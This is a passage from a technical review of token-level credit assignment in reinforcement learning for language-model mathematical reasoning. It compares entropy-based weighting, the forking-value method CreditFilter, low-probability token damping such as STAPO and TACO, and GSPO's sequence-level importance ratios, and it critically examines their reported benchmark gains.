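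where $\pi_v$ is the probability of $v$. Only the gap between the two advantages matters, because adding the same amount to both has no average effect. For the uncertain token, the gap is 2.31 under GRPO, 2.53 with the capped bonus and 2.54 under HAPO. Although the capped bonus halves the penalty and HAPO increases it, their average effects in this group are nearly identical.

HAPO and the capped bonus differ on easier prompts. If six of the eight responses are correct, the gap is again 2.31 under GRPO and 2.54 under HAPO, but only 2.09 with the capped bonus. HAPO therefore strengthens learning at uncertain tokens on both hard and easy prompts, while the capped bonus strengthens it on hard prompts and weakens it on easy ones. As with a change of baseline, noise and clipping can still make the methods behave differently in practice.

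### Why entropy limits credit but does not measure it

He and colleagues support HAPO with a result from information theory. Suppose someone knows the text so far and then learns whether the final answer was correct. The mutual information $I$ measures how much this news tells them, on average, about which token the model chose next. It equals the uncertainty about the token before the news minus the uncertainty that remains:

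$$I(\text{token};\text{outcome}) = H(\text{token}) - H(\text{token}\mid\text{outcome}) \le H(\text{token})$$

The bound holds because the remaining uncertainty cannot be negative. At the nearly certain position, the token and the outcome can share at most 0.11 units of information, so on average that position cannot influence the outcome much.

High entropy only means that a large influence is possible. In the earlier case of "so" and "thus", the entropy is 0.69 if both are equally likely, but the mutual information between the token and the outcome is zero. If one token always led to success and the other always to failure, the entropy would be the same but the mutual information would be 0.69. He and colleagues therefore call entropy a ceiling on credit, not an estimate of it.

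The ceiling is also least useful for the tokens where these methods concentrate their updates. A right-or-wrong outcome has an entropy of at most $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, so no token can share more information with it than that. The most uncertain fifth of tokens had entropies above 0.672, so the effective ceiling is the same for nearly all of them and cannot be used to rank them.

The bound applies to averages, not to individual responses. Suppose that after "12 × 15 =" the model writes "170" with probability 0.01, and that it always fails when it does and succeeds otherwise. The mutual information is only 0.06, yet "170" causes every failure. Because the entropy at this position is low, HAPO reduces the penalty on "170" by up to 10%, and the mask removes the penalty completely. Methods that penalise confident positions more would handle this case better.

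### Training on one quadrant at a time

To find out which tokens drive learning, He and colleagues divided them into four quadrants by whether the response was correct and whether the token's entropy was above or below the group's average. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B four times, each time using only the tokens in one quadrant for updates.

Training used about 40,000 mathematics problems and lasted 120 steps, with 256 prompts per step and eight responses per prompt. Each result is the average of two runs, evaluated on AIME 2024 with 32 attempts per problem.

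Within correct responses, uncertain tokens were more useful to train on. Training on confident tokens took 5.5 times as many steps to reach the same average accuracy, and its pass@32 was 12% lower. Entropy also collapsed, so the model's attempts became too similar. With 256 attempts per problem, the model solved fewer AIME problems than it had before this training.

Training on the uncertain tokens in wrong responses converged about 1.5 times as fast as training on the confident ones and reached a higher average accuracy. Both versions improved the model and kept more entropy than training on correct responses did.

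The experiment shows that, at least for this model, training only on confident tokens in correct responses works poorly. It also suggests that confident tokens are not the most useful ones to penalise. The speed comparison is less informative because confident tokens produce much smaller updates, and the experiment did not equalise update sizes.

The averaging argument above does not fully explain the experiment's results. It implies that, for any one prompt, training only on correct responses and training only on wrong ones should move the model in the same average direction, yet entropy behaved very differently in the two cases. One possible reason is that the experiment used each batch for eight updates, so noise and clipping could have affected the results. Another is that GRPO's advantages for correct responses are largest in magnitude on hard prompts, while those for wrong responses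 are largest on easy ones.

### Why masking does not settle the weighting

The quadrant experiment removed three groups of tokens, whereas HAPO changes their weights by at most 10%. A group of tokens that is insufficient or even harmful on its own may still deserve more weight when the rest are present.

Li and colleagues found a clear example of this using attention entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its attention over earlier text when it produces a token:

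$$H_t^{\text{att}} = -\frac{1}{\log N_t}\sum_{j=1}^{N_t} a_{t,j}\log a_{t,j}$$

Here $a_{t,j}$ is the share of attention on position $j$, averaged over the attention heads in one layer, and $N_t$ is the number of visible positions. A value near 0 means the model relied on a few earlier tokens, and a value near 1 means it drew on many. This measure differs from uncertainty about the next token, and its correlation with that uncertainty was only −0.19 across about 98,000 tokens.

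Training only on the fifth of tokens with the highest attention entropy collapsed in five of eight runs and averaged 22.1%. However, the three runs that survived reached 12.3% accuracy on AIME, compared with 5.8% for training on all tokens. Keeping every token but giving more weight to those with high attention entropy scored 35.8%, above the 34.4% for equal weights. Giving more weight to tokens with low attention entropy at first, then gradually shifting it to those with high attention entropy, raised the average to 37.2%. Extra weight on tokens with high attention entropy therefore helped, even though training on them alone gave a low average.

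He and colleagues tested HAPO's approach more directly by removing its adjustment from one quadrant at a time, leaving those tokens with their ordinary GRPO advantage. The full method averaged 48.6% over six benchmarks. The average fell to 47.2% without the extra penalty on uncertain tokens in wrong responses, the largest drop of the four, and to 47.4% without the adjustment for uncertain tokens in correct responses.

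However, about half of the drop to 47.2% came from AIME 2024, where accuracy fell from 39.8% to 35.7%. Raising $\alpha$ from 0.2 to 0.3 produced the same fall on that benchmark, although it only raises the maximum adjustment from 10% to 15%. At $\alpha=0.1$, accuracy there was 39.4%. Such a sudden drop is more likely to be noise than an effect of slightly stronger weighting, and the result of removing the penalty could be noise too.

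He and colleagues also compared the methods directly:

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DeepScaleR-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 47.2% | 55.1% |
| 80/20 mask | 47.9% | 53.7% |
| Capped bonus | 47.9% | 56.3% |
| HAPO | 48.6% | 57.0% |

HAPO beat the capped bonus by 0.7 points with both models. The two methods treat uncertain tokens in wrong responses in opposite ways, but the gap is too small to decide which treatment is better, and the methods also differ in how they treat correct responses. A cleaner test would keep HAPO's formula for correct responses, reverse its adjustment for wrong ones, and run both versions with several random seeds.

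## Setting token weights from measured forks

The methods in the previous section use entropy as a stand-in for how much a token matters and set their weights with hand-chosen constants. In *CreditFilter*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) instead measured how much the choice of a token changes the chance of a correct answer. This measurement takes too much compute to repeat during training, so they made it on the base model and looked for a pattern that a training run could reproduce from the model's probabilities alone.

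### The forking value

Let $Q(s,x)$ be the probability that the model ends with a correct answer after appending token $x$ to the text $s$. The forking value of a position is the variance of this probability over the tokens the model might choose:

$$\nu = \text{Var}_{x\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s)}\,Q(s,x)$$

It is zero when every possible token leads to the same chance of success, and large when likely tokens lead to very different chances.

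*Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return* (Karino, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi, 2020) used almost the same quantity outside language modelling. In a maze with one gap in a wall of cliffs, this quantity was highest at the gap. An agent that rarely moved at random in such places learned the shortest path in a median of 6,450 steps instead of 22,815. Karino and colleagues gave all actions equal weight, which would not work for text because nearly all tokens in a vocabulary are nonsense at any given position. Zhao and colleagues weight each token by its probability. This weighting fits the hypothesis in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) that replacing a single token with a probable alternative can change the outcome of a whole text.

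The forking value is the product of two factors, $\nu = C\kappa$, where

$$C = 1-\sum_x \pi_x^2, \qquad \kappa = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[(Q_K-Q_L)^2 \mid K\ne L\right]$$

The fork probability $C$ is the chance that two independent draws of the next token, $K$ and $L$, differ. The fork consequence $\kappa$ is half the average squared gap in success probability when they do. Consider three positions, each with two possible tokens:

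| Position | $C$ | $\kappa$ | $\nu$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even choice, success rates 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Even choice between synonyms | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 99-to-1 choice, success rates 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.006 |

The first two positions have the same entropy, which is the weakness already seen with "so" and "thus". *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives "company" and "company's" as another example.

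The third position has a low value because the model seldom takes the bad option. As with the rare "170" in the previous section, a measure based on averages assigns little credit to a rare mistake, even one that sharply lowers the reward.

### Why the values add up to the reward variance

Let $V_t$ be the chance of success just before token $t$. The token's true advantage is the change it causes in that chance, $\delta_t = Q(s_t,x_t) - V_t$. Over a response, these changes add up to $R - V$, where $V$ is the initial chance of success. *OPPO* (2026) calls this total a credit budget.

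Now square the total and average over all responses to the prompt. Each change averages zero whatever came before it, so the products of changes at different positions also average zero. Only the squares remain, and the average square at a position is its forking value. The average square of $R - V$ is the variance of a right-or-wrong reward, so

$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}[\nu_t] = V(1-V)$$

Suppose the first token is an even choice between two branches with success rates of 0.9 and 0.1. The prompt's overall success rate is then 0.5, and its reward variance is 0.25. The first token accounts for 0.16 of that variance. The later tokens account for the remaining 0.09, which is the variance within either branch (0.9 × 0.1).

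This identity fixes only the average, over a prompt's responses, of the sum of forking values in each response. Suppose one first token guarantees success and another, equally likely, leaves the chance of success at 0.5. The forking values then add up to 0.06 along the first branch and 0.31 along the second, and only their average equals the variance of 0.19. Zhao and colleagues take the identity as a reason to divide credit within each response, but they acknowledge that it doesn't show that every response should get the same total credit.

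### Measuring a fork by branching

To measure a forking value, Zhao and colleagues stop a response at a chosen position, try several next tokens, let the model finish the response many times from each, and grade the answers.

The variance of the measured success rates would overstate the true variance. Suppose two equally likely tokens both lead to success half the time, so the true variance is zero. With eight continuations from each, the measured rates usually differ by chance, and their variance averages 0.016. That is four times the average value Zhao and colleagues found among the most uncertain 2.5% of tokens in correct responses. Their estimator removes this bias by comparing pairs of separate continuations, although a single estimate can be negative.

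The first set of measurements covered 24 positions in each of 294 correct and 672 wrong responses from Qwen3-8B-Base. At each position, there was one branch for the sampled token and one for each of the three most likely alternatives, with eight continuations per branch. The second set covered 400 correct and 400 wrong responses, used 48 continuations per branch and added branches for a sample of unlikely tokens. Its 3.58 million continuations took 6.2 hours on 16 GPUs.

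Measuring every token takes far more compute. In *Cliff Tokens*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) had seven models each answer 230 problems once, then estimated the chance of success after each token from 64 continuations. This took 4,047 GPU-hours, or 2.5 per response. At that rate, measuring the 2,048 responses in one of Zhao and colleagues' training steps would take about 5,000 GPU-hours.

Even 64 continuations leave considerable noise. Ko and colleagues flagged tokens where the estimated chance of success fell by more than a threshold of at least 0.18. For Qwen3-8B, the model had chosen 48% of the flagged tokens with a probability above 0.99. Such a token cannot lower the true chance of success by more than 0.01, because the chance before it is an average over possible next tokens in which it already has over 99% of the weight. If the continuations came from the same distribution, these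 drops must be measurement errors. Zhao and colleagues reduce the noise by averaging over many positions with similar entropy ranks.

### What the measurements show

The entropy rank $q$ runs from near 0 for the most uncertain token in a response to 1 for the least uncertain. The second set of measurements gave these averages:

| Entropy rank | $C$, correct | $C$, wrong | 1,000 × $\nu$, correct | 1,000 × $\nu$, wrong |
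|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.25% | 0.87 | 0.94 | 8.21 | 1.84 |
| 5–7.5% | 0.56 | 0.72 | 1.44 | 0.42 |
| 20–30% | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| 60–80% | 0.004 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The fork probability falls roughly exponentially with rank. In the first set of measurements, it halved every 11.1% of the ranking in correct responses and every 15.5% in wrong ones, a distance Zhao and colleagues call the width. The actual curve falls more slowly than a single exponential at the top of the ranking and faster at the bottom.

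Within the top 20% of tokens, the fork consequence is roughly flat except at the very top. In correct responses, it is about six times as large in the top 0.25% (about two tokens per response) as between ranks 2.5% and 20%. The typical gap in success rate between two different choices is about 14 percentage points in the top group and 6 points in the lower one. Beyond the top 20%, the estimates are too noisy to show whether the consequence stays flat.

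The most uncertain 20% of tokens hold 62% of the forking value in correct responses and 82% in wrong ones. This supports concentrating updates on uncertain tokens, but updating only those 20% would discard the other 38% of the forking value in correct responses.

Seven other models showed a similar exponential decline in fork probability. Six Qwen models had widths of 0.071 to 0.108, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a width of 0.267, so a width measured on one model may not suit another. The evidence for these models covers mainly the fork probability, because the estimates of the forking value were very uncertain with 60 to 120 responses per model.

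The widths also changed during training. From about step 300, the width for correct responses was about 0.05, half its original value, while the width for wrong responses had roughly doubled to 0.34. Zhao and colleagues also tested a version called CreditFilter-D, which re-estimates the widths from each batch's probabilities.

### From forking values to weights

Once the outcome is known, the average credit a token deserves is proportional to its forking value. In the even choice with success rates of 0.9 and 0.1, 90% of correct responses contain the better token, which raised the chance of success by 0.4, and 10% contain the worse one, which lowered it by 0.4. The average change among correct responses is therefore +0.32, or $\nu/V$. Among wrong responses it is −0.32, or $-\nu/(1-V)$.

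Zhao and colleagues prove that, among weights that can't reverse the sign of the advantage, the one with the smallest mean squared error follows these averages. Like uniform credit, this weight still reinforces the 10% of correct responses that chose the worse token.

The training rule differs from this result by two approximations. The rule ignores the factors $1/V$ and $1/(1-V)$, which barely changed the shape of the measured curve. The proof also assumes that, given the earlier text and the outcome, a token's rank provides no further information about its effect. This may not hold, because the rank depends on later tokens. In a test on the base model, the assumption held within sampling error except for the top 0.25% of tokens in correct responses, whose effects were about 1.5 times as large as it implied.

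CreditFilter then treats the fork consequence as constant and weights tokens by the exponential curve of the fork probability:

$$w(q) = \max\left(2^{-q/\lambda},\ \varepsilon\right)$$

The width $\lambda$ is 0.10 for correct responses and 0.14 for wrong ones. The floor $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 for correct responses and 0 for wrong ones.

| Rank | Correct response | Wrong response |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | $2^{-0.5} = 0.71$ | $2^{-0.36} = 0.78$ |
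| 0.5 | 0.10 (floor, since $2^{-5} = 0.03$) | $2^{-3.57} = 0.08$ |

Without the floor, the narrower curve would give correct responses an average weight of 0.144, compared with 0.200 for wrong ones. The floor raises the average for correct responses to 0.196. It also keeps a small positive update on confident tokens, including those that end the reasoning and state the answer.

### Difficulty damping and the fallback

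CreditFilter multiplies the advantage of each correct response by $1-\hat{p}$, where $\hat{p}$ is the share of responses in its group that are correct. Incorrect responses keep their full advantage. In a group with seven correct responses out of eight, the advantage of each correct response falls from +0.38 to +0.05, while that of the incorrect response stays at −2.65.

Under uniform token weights, damping shrinks the average update by at most a quarter and keeps its direction. At a success rate of $p$, wrong responses supply a fraction $p$ of the average push towards success, so damping multiplies the size of the update by $1-p+p^2$.

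*F-GRPO* (2026) instead multiplies every advantage in the group by $(1-\hat{p})^\gamma$, so with $\gamma=1$ the advantage of the lone failure above would also shrink, to −0.33. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) multiplies the reward for correct responses by 0.1 on every prompt, and reports a better balance between accuracy and variety than PPO or GRPO.

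Combining damping with the token weights in the running example, where two of eight responses are correct, gives these advantages:

| Token | GRPO, correct | CreditFilter, correct | GRPO, wrong | CreditFilter, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 0.05 | +1.73 | +0.92 | −0.58 | −0.45 |
| Rank 0.5 | +1.73 | +0.13 | −0.58 | −0.05 |

The token at rank 0.05 now has seven to nine times the weight of the one at rank 0.5. This ratio matters, but the smaller overall size matters little because the Adam optimizer used for training largely cancels a constant scaling of the gradient.

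The last component is a fallback to uniform token weights when the model becomes very uncertain. Zhao and colleagues suspect that many high-entropy tokens are then interchangeable wording, so their rank no longer identifies forks. The final weight is

$$g\left[(1-m) + m\,w(q)\right], \qquad m = \text{clip}\left(\frac{3.0-\bar{H}}{1.5},\,0,\,1\right)$$

where $g$ is the damping factor and $\bar{H}$ is the average entropy of the batch. At an average entropy of 1.5 or less, the rank weights apply in full. At 2.25, a token with a rank weight of 0.1 gets 0.55 before damping, and from 3.0 every token gets 1. In the main run, the rank weights applied in full in 64% of steps and not at all in 8%.

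### Results against DAPO and other methods

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base for 400 steps on DAPO's problem set, with 128 prompts per step and 16 responses per prompt. They repeated the main comparison with three random orders of the training prompts. The scores are mean@32, averaged over three late checkpoints:

| Prompt order | MATH500, CreditFilter / DAPO | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
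| First | 87.6 / 83.0 | 33.8 / 24.4 | 27.7 / 17.7 |
| Second | 83.1 / 85.8 | 27.8 / 25.6 | 21.7 / 19.2 |
| Third | 87.2 / 66.0 | 36.0 / 16.3 | 27.9 / 13.1 |
| Average | 86.0 / 78.3 | 32.6 / 22.1 | 25.8 / 16.7 |

CreditFilter scored higher than DAPO in all six AIME comparisons, but DAPO scored higher in one of the three on MATH500. The average gains depend heavily on the third order, in which DAPO did very badly. Without it, they fall from 7.7, 10.5 and 9.1 points to about 1, 6 and 6. With only three pairs, a standard paired test finds no significant difference on any of the three benchmarks.

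The DAPO baseline was also weak. Zhao and colleagues note that Wang and colleagues reported 89.2%, 33.3% and 25.4% for DAPO with the same model and training problems, close to CreditFilter's scores. Wang and colleagues used four times as many prompts per step and reported their best checkpoint, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. In Zhao and colleagues' first DAPO run, entropy stayed above 3 after step 263, and entropy that high had coincided with lower accuracy in their pilot runs. Part of CreditFilter's advantage may come from avoiding this instability.

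The other methods had one run each, with the first prompt order:

| Method | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CreditFilter | 87.6 | 33.8 | 27.7 |
| CreditFilter-D | 88.7 | 36.7 | 26.8 |
| GRPO | 83.3 | 26.3 | 18.4 |
| 80/20 mask | 82.7 | 30.2 | 23.6 |
| SC-GRPO | 83.8 | 26.9 | 16.8 |
| STARE | 82.4 | 18.9 | 15.6 |

SC-GRPO gives more weight to tokens whose predicted probabilities change when the model sees a correct solution. STARE reweights surprising tokens to keep entropy near a target. In this run, it did so only between steps 10 and 39 and otherwise behaved like DAPO, yet it finished 5.5 points below DAPO on AIME 2024, which suggests how much single runs can vary.

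### What the ablations show

Zhao and colleagues also changed one component of CreditFilter at a time, again with a single run each. The table gives the difference from the full method in percentage points:

| Change | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranks | −2.7 | −8.3 | −6.0 |
| Reversed ranks | −18.2 | −16.2 | −15.8 |
| Ranks across the batch | −5.0 | −7.4 | −8.3 |
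| Both widths doubled | −15.4 | −12.0 | −8.7 |
| Equal weights for the top 20%, none for the rest | −2.2 | +4.2 | +0.3 |
| No damping | −8.4 | −3.4 | −4.9 |
| Damping with uniform token weights | −16.3 | −17.0 | −13.9 |
| No floor | −1.4 | 0.0 | −2.3 |
| No fallback | −3.4 | −1.1 | −4.4 |

Reversing the ranks puts the most weight on the tokens the model is most confident about. With this weighting, entropy collapsed to 0.01 and accuracy fell sharply on all three benchmarks. This is consistent with the earlier quadrant experiment, in which training only on confident tokens in correct responses also made entropy collapse.

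The result with random ranks is harder to interpret. Random weights should average out to uniform ones, so this run should have resembled the one with damping and uniform weights. Yet it scored 13.6 points higher on MATH500 and about 8 points higher on each AIME. The extra noise or the limit on gradient size may have made a difference, or training runs may vary this much. Either way, a gap of several points between two single runs is weak evidence about which tokens should get credit.

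The evidence for matching the width to the measured curve is mixed. Doubling the widths lowered scores by 9 to 15 points, but the top-20% rule, which has no fitted curve, did about as well as CreditFilter. Over three prompt orders, the rule averaged 81.7% on MATH500, 34.7% on AIME 2024 and 26.1% on AIME 2025. One of its MATH500 scores was 72.2%, the same as the run with doubled widths, so part of the apparent harm from doubling may be due to chance.

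Zhao and colleagues also scored how closely each set of weights matched the measured forking values, on a scale where a perfect match is 1. These scores don't predict accuracy well:

| Weights | Correct responses | Wrong responses |
|---|---|---|
| CreditFilter | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Doubled widths | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Top 20% | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Uniform | 0.21 | 0.16 |

For correct responses, doubled widths match the forking values much better than the top-20% rule does, but led to much lower accuracy. CreditFilter's clearest benefit over the simple rule was shorter output. Its evaluation responses were 17–28% shorter on average, and fewer reached the length limit without an answer.

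Damping and the token weights seem to work best together. Compared with DAPO, the token weights without damping scored 4 points lower on MATH500 but 5 to 6 points higher on the two AIME sets. At the last checkpoint, 11–16% of responses hit the length limit before answering. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the weights remove too much reinforcement from the tokens that finish a response. Damping gives wrong responses on easy prompts a larger share of the update, which may discourage digressions. With both, the share of responses without an answer fell to 4% or less.

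### Ranking within a response or across a batch

Wrong responses tend to be longer and more uncertain than correct ones. In the measurements on the base model, average entropy fell to about 1.05 at rank 0.125 in correct responses and at rank 0.25 in wrong ones. A method that keeps all tokens in a batch with entropy above 1.05 would keep 125 tokens from a typical correct response of 1,000 tokens and 500 from a wrong response of 2,000. The wrong response would then have four times the influence of the correct one, although it is only twice as long. Keeping the top 20% of each response would leave 200 and 400 tokens, which preserves the two-to-one ratio.

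The measured forking values are also evidence against this shift. Tokens in wrong responses were more likely to fork, but their forks mattered less, and for most ranks their forking values were well below those in correct responses. Ranking across the batch therefore moves weight towards responses whose uncertain tokens have less effect on the outcome.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) had already found in *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* that a batch-wide cutoff at the 80th percentile of entropy can mark only 4.34% of tokens as uncertain in a low-entropy response. Their method, Archer, ranks tokens by entropy within each response instead. It does not change the advantage, but allows larger probability changes for the top 20% of tokens and keeps the rest closer to the original model.

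Zhao and colleagues applied the mask's top-20% rule in their DAPO setup and compared ranking tokens across the batch with ranking them within each response. Ranking within each response raised accuracy from 74.1% to 82.5% on MATH500, from 19.3% to 32.2% on AIME 2024 and from 14.9% to 26.3% on AIME 2025. However, the 80/20 mask trained with its original script, which also ranks across responses, reached 82.7%, 30.2% and 23.6%. Compared with that version, ranking within each response gained only 2 to 3 points on AIME and nothing on MATH500.

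Results from Archer also suggest a small gain. With Qwen3-4B, a version of Archer that trained only on the top 20% of tokens in each response averaged 66.0% over six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 65.0% for the 80/20 mask. The two runs also differed in other settings. Also training on the remaining tokens, under tighter limits, raised the average to 67.1%.

### Longer responses and equal training tokens

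Models trained with CreditFilter generate about 2.8 to 4.3 times as many tokens before answering as models trained with DAPO. Over the same number of steps, CreditFilter trained on 6.04 billion tokens and DAPO on 2.87 billion. Training took about 145 hours with CreditFilter and 70 with DAPO on the same 16 GPUs.

To compare them at equal training tokens, Zhao and colleagues continued the first DAPO run to step 600, but its accuracy hardly changed. After about 4.2 billion tokens, the scores were:

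| Method | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CreditFilter, step 300 | 85.0 | 29.9 | 25.0 |
| DAPO, step 575 | 82.9 | 25.6 | 20.4 |

CreditFilter leads by 2 to 5 points in this comparison, about half its lead at equal steps with the same prompt order. Extra training tokens therefore don't explain the whole gain, but the comparison covers only one prompt order.

The benefit also depends on the response length limit. With a limit of about 4,000 tokens, CreditFilter scored 77.9% on MATH500, below DAPO's 82.7%, because many of CreditFilter's responses had not reached an answer. CreditFilter led on all three benchmarks once the limit was about 8,000 tokens. A majority vote over three DAPO responses used more tokens than one CreditFilter response but scored lower on every benchmark.

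It is also unclear whether CreditFilter mainly changes the model's predictions at the tokens it targets. In short training continuations from three checkpoints, its weights changed predictions 1.4 to 2.3 times as much as uniform weights did, without changing the model's parameters more. But only 24–36% of the change in predictions was at the most uncertain 20% of tokens, compared with 29–37% under uniform weights. All tokens share the same parameters, so an update aimed at a few uncertain tokens also changes predictions at the others.

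All CreditFilter training runs used the same base model and the same set of mathematics problems. Nobody has reported whether measuring the width on a model such as Llama, whose curve is more than twice as wide, would produce a similar gain.

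## Unusual responses and improbable tokens

CreditFilter and the entropy methods weight a token by its position, but the size of the update also depends on which token the model sampled there. An improbable token gets a large update even when its response has an ordinary score. Its importance ratio can also become extreme, because the maximum ratio is one divided by the token's original probability. That maximum is 1.11 for a token sampled at probability 0.9 and 100 for one sampled at 0.01.

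### Why improbable tokens get large updates

A model turns its raw scores $z_v$ into probabilities with the softmax function, $p_v = e^{z_v}/\sum_u e^{z_u}$. The logarithm of the sampled token's probability is $\log p_k = z_k - \log\sum_u e^{z_u}$, and its derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial \log p_k}{\partial z_k} = 1-p_k, \qquad \frac{\partial \log p_k}{\partial z_v} = -p_v \quad (v \neq k)$$

With advantage $A$, a token of probability 0.01 therefore gets a push of $0.99A$ on its raw score, while one of probability 0.9 gets $0.1A$. The pushes on all the other tokens add up to $-(1-p_k)A$, so the whole gradient shrinks in the same way as $p_k$ approaches 1. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, prove similar bounds for every layer of the network. They also measured the gradient over all parameters and found it roughly proportional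 to $1-p_k$.

These large updates for rare tokens offset the smaller but more frequent updates for common ones. Suppose a position has two possible tokens, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the choice makes no difference to the answer. If the advantage is +1 either way, the common token's score rises by 0.1 in nine samples out of ten and falls by 0.9 in the tenth, so the changes cancel. Damping the rare token's update leaves a net push towards the common token when the advantage is positive, and away from it when the advantage is negative. GRPO's advantages sum to zero over a group, so damping rare tokens in all responses has little net effect on such a choice, but damping them only in correct responses makes the model more certain of the common token.

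The large updates from improbable tokens interfere with the learning of other tokens, because all tokens share the same parameters. Yang and colleagues studied this interference on Knights and Knaves, logic puzzles in which some characters always tell the truth and the others always lie. When they updated a 7-billion-parameter model using only tokens with probabilities below 0.25, the probabilities of tokens above 0.75 changed more than when they trained on those high-probability tokens directly. After an ordinary update, slightly fewer than half of the tokens with probabilities above 0.75 and a positive advantage had become more likely.

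The first remedy, Advantage Reweighting, multiplies each token's advantage by $\alpha p + (1-\alpha)$, where $p$ is the token's probability. With $\alpha=0.3$, the weights are 0.70 for the token with probability 0.01 and 0.97 for the one with probability 0.9, which narrows the gap between their updates from 9.9-fold to 7.2-fold. The second remedy, Lopti, updates tokens with probabilities up to 0.5 first and the rest afterwards, so the second update can correct side effects of the first. When the order was reversed, accuracy fell below GRPO's and training eventually collapsed.

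On the puzzles, reweighting improved on GRPO by 35.9% with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, Lopti by 38.5%, and the two together by 46.2%. Gains on mathematics were much smaller, at 0.6 to 1.3 points with Qwen2.5-7B, and combining the methods added nothing. In a separate comparison over eight benchmarks in *Right Answer, Wrong Tokens* (Lou, Xu and colleagues, 2026), reweighting gained 0.2 to 1.1 points on three models. On the puzzles, values of $\alpha$ outside 0.2 to 0.3 could do worse than GRPO.

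### Stray tokens in correct responses

Lou and colleagues show a response that contained broken formulas, Korean text and the word "Daisy" before it restated a geometry problem and solved it correctly. Its advantage was +2.65, the value for the only correct response in a group of eight. Uniform credit assignment gives every token that same advantage, including the stray ones.

Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *STAPO*, argue that such tokens make long training runs unstable. An improbable token is normal where the model is uncertain. Where the model is confident, it is more likely to be a slip of random sampling. STAPO therefore removes a token from the update if

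- its response has a positive advantage,
- its probability is below 0.002, and
- its entropy is below the 75th percentile for such rare tokens in the batch.

After the start of training, this removed less than 0.01% of all tokens.

STAPO's paper also cites gradient size, but that explains little of the difference between confident and uncertain positions. The gradient's length is $|A|\sqrt{1-2p_k+\sum_v p_v^2}$. For a token of probability 0.01, it is $1.39|A|$ if another token has probability 0.98, and $0.99|A|$ if a hundred tokens are equally likely. The better reason for choosing confident positions is that a rare token there is more likely to be a mistake.

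STAPO adds its mask to JustRL, a simple recipe that uses DAPO's looser upper clipping and token-level averaging. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, first when sampling from the model's full distribution, then at a lower temperature (0.7) with the least likely tokens cut off:

| Model | JustRL → STAPO, full distribution | JustRL → STAPO, tail cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 31.1 → 36.9 | 34.7 → 36.7 |
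| Qwen3-8B-Base | 50.7 → 61.0 | 56.4 → 60.2 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 55.7 → 67.8 | 66.7 → 67.8 |

With the largest model, STAPO's gain falls from 12 points to 1 when the sampler excludes improbable tokens. Much of its benefit therefore comes from sampling fewer improbable tokens, which a user can also achieve by changing the sampling settings.

When Liu and colleagues removed every low-probability token from correct responses, entropy collapsed and accuracy fell. This is expected from the two-token example above, because damping rare tokens only in correct responses pushes the model towards its common choices. Removing rare tokens where the model was uncertain, instead of where it was confident, also did much worse than STAPO.

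Lou and colleagues reduce credit gradually instead of removing it. Their method, TACO, compares how surprising the sampled token was with how surprising a token at that position is on average, which is the entropy. Their formula simplifies to

$$r = \log\alpha - \log p - H, \qquad w = \begin{cases} 1-\lambda(1-e^{-r}) & r>0 \\ 1 & r \le 0\end{cases}$$

with $\alpha=0.01$ and $\lambda=0.9$. The weight $w$ multiplies positive advantages only. Take a token with probability 0.001. At the nearly certain position from the earlier examples ($H=0.11$), its weight is 0.20, and at the uncertain one ($H=1.28$), it is 0.42. The wrong product "170", at a probability of 0.01, would escape both methods and keep its full positive credit.

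TACO beat GRPO by 2.2 to 3.2 points on four models, averaged over eight benchmarks and three runs. STAPO gained only 0.7 to 1.1 points in the same experiments, perhaps because training lasted at most 300 steps, while Liu and colleagues trained for over 3,000.

In an ablation on the 1.7-billion-parameter model, TACO scored 31.7%. Choosing the weights by probability alone gave 29.8%, and by entropy alone 28.5%. Applying equally strong reductions to random tokens gave 27.0%, below GRPO's 28.6%. Reducing the weights of a few random tokens should hardly matter, so this drop suggests that single runs are noisy.

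### Extreme importance ratios

GRPO's clipping is one-sided, so a token whose importance ratio has reached 10 contributes nothing to the gradient if its advantage is +1, but gets ten times the normal penalty if its advantage is −1.

A penalised token can still become more likely because updates for other tokens change the shared parameters. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks called experts, are especially prone to sudden changes. In *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) report that each update of a 48-layer model changed about 10% of the experts chosen for the same response.

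Their method, GSPO, replaces the separate ratios with one for the whole response, the geometric mean:

$$s_i = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\rho_{i,t}\right)^{1/|y_i|}$$

GSPO clips $s_i$, the geometric mean of the token ratios in a response, and gives every token in the response the same weight. An outlier raises the geometric mean less than the arithmetic mean. For ratios of 1, 1, 1 and 10, the geometric mean is 1.78 and the arithmetic mean is 3.25. In a response of 1,000 tokens, a single ratio of 10 raises $s_i$ only to 1.0023 if the others are 1.

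Zheng and colleagues set correspondingly tight limits for GSPO, 0.9997 and 1.0004. One token with a ratio of 10 would still remove a response with a positive advantage from the update, unless the response had at least about 5,800 tokens and the other ratios were close to 1. GSPO clipped about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO, yet learned faster for the same compute on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. GRPO had to reuse the original choice of experts to train that model properly, but GSPO did not.

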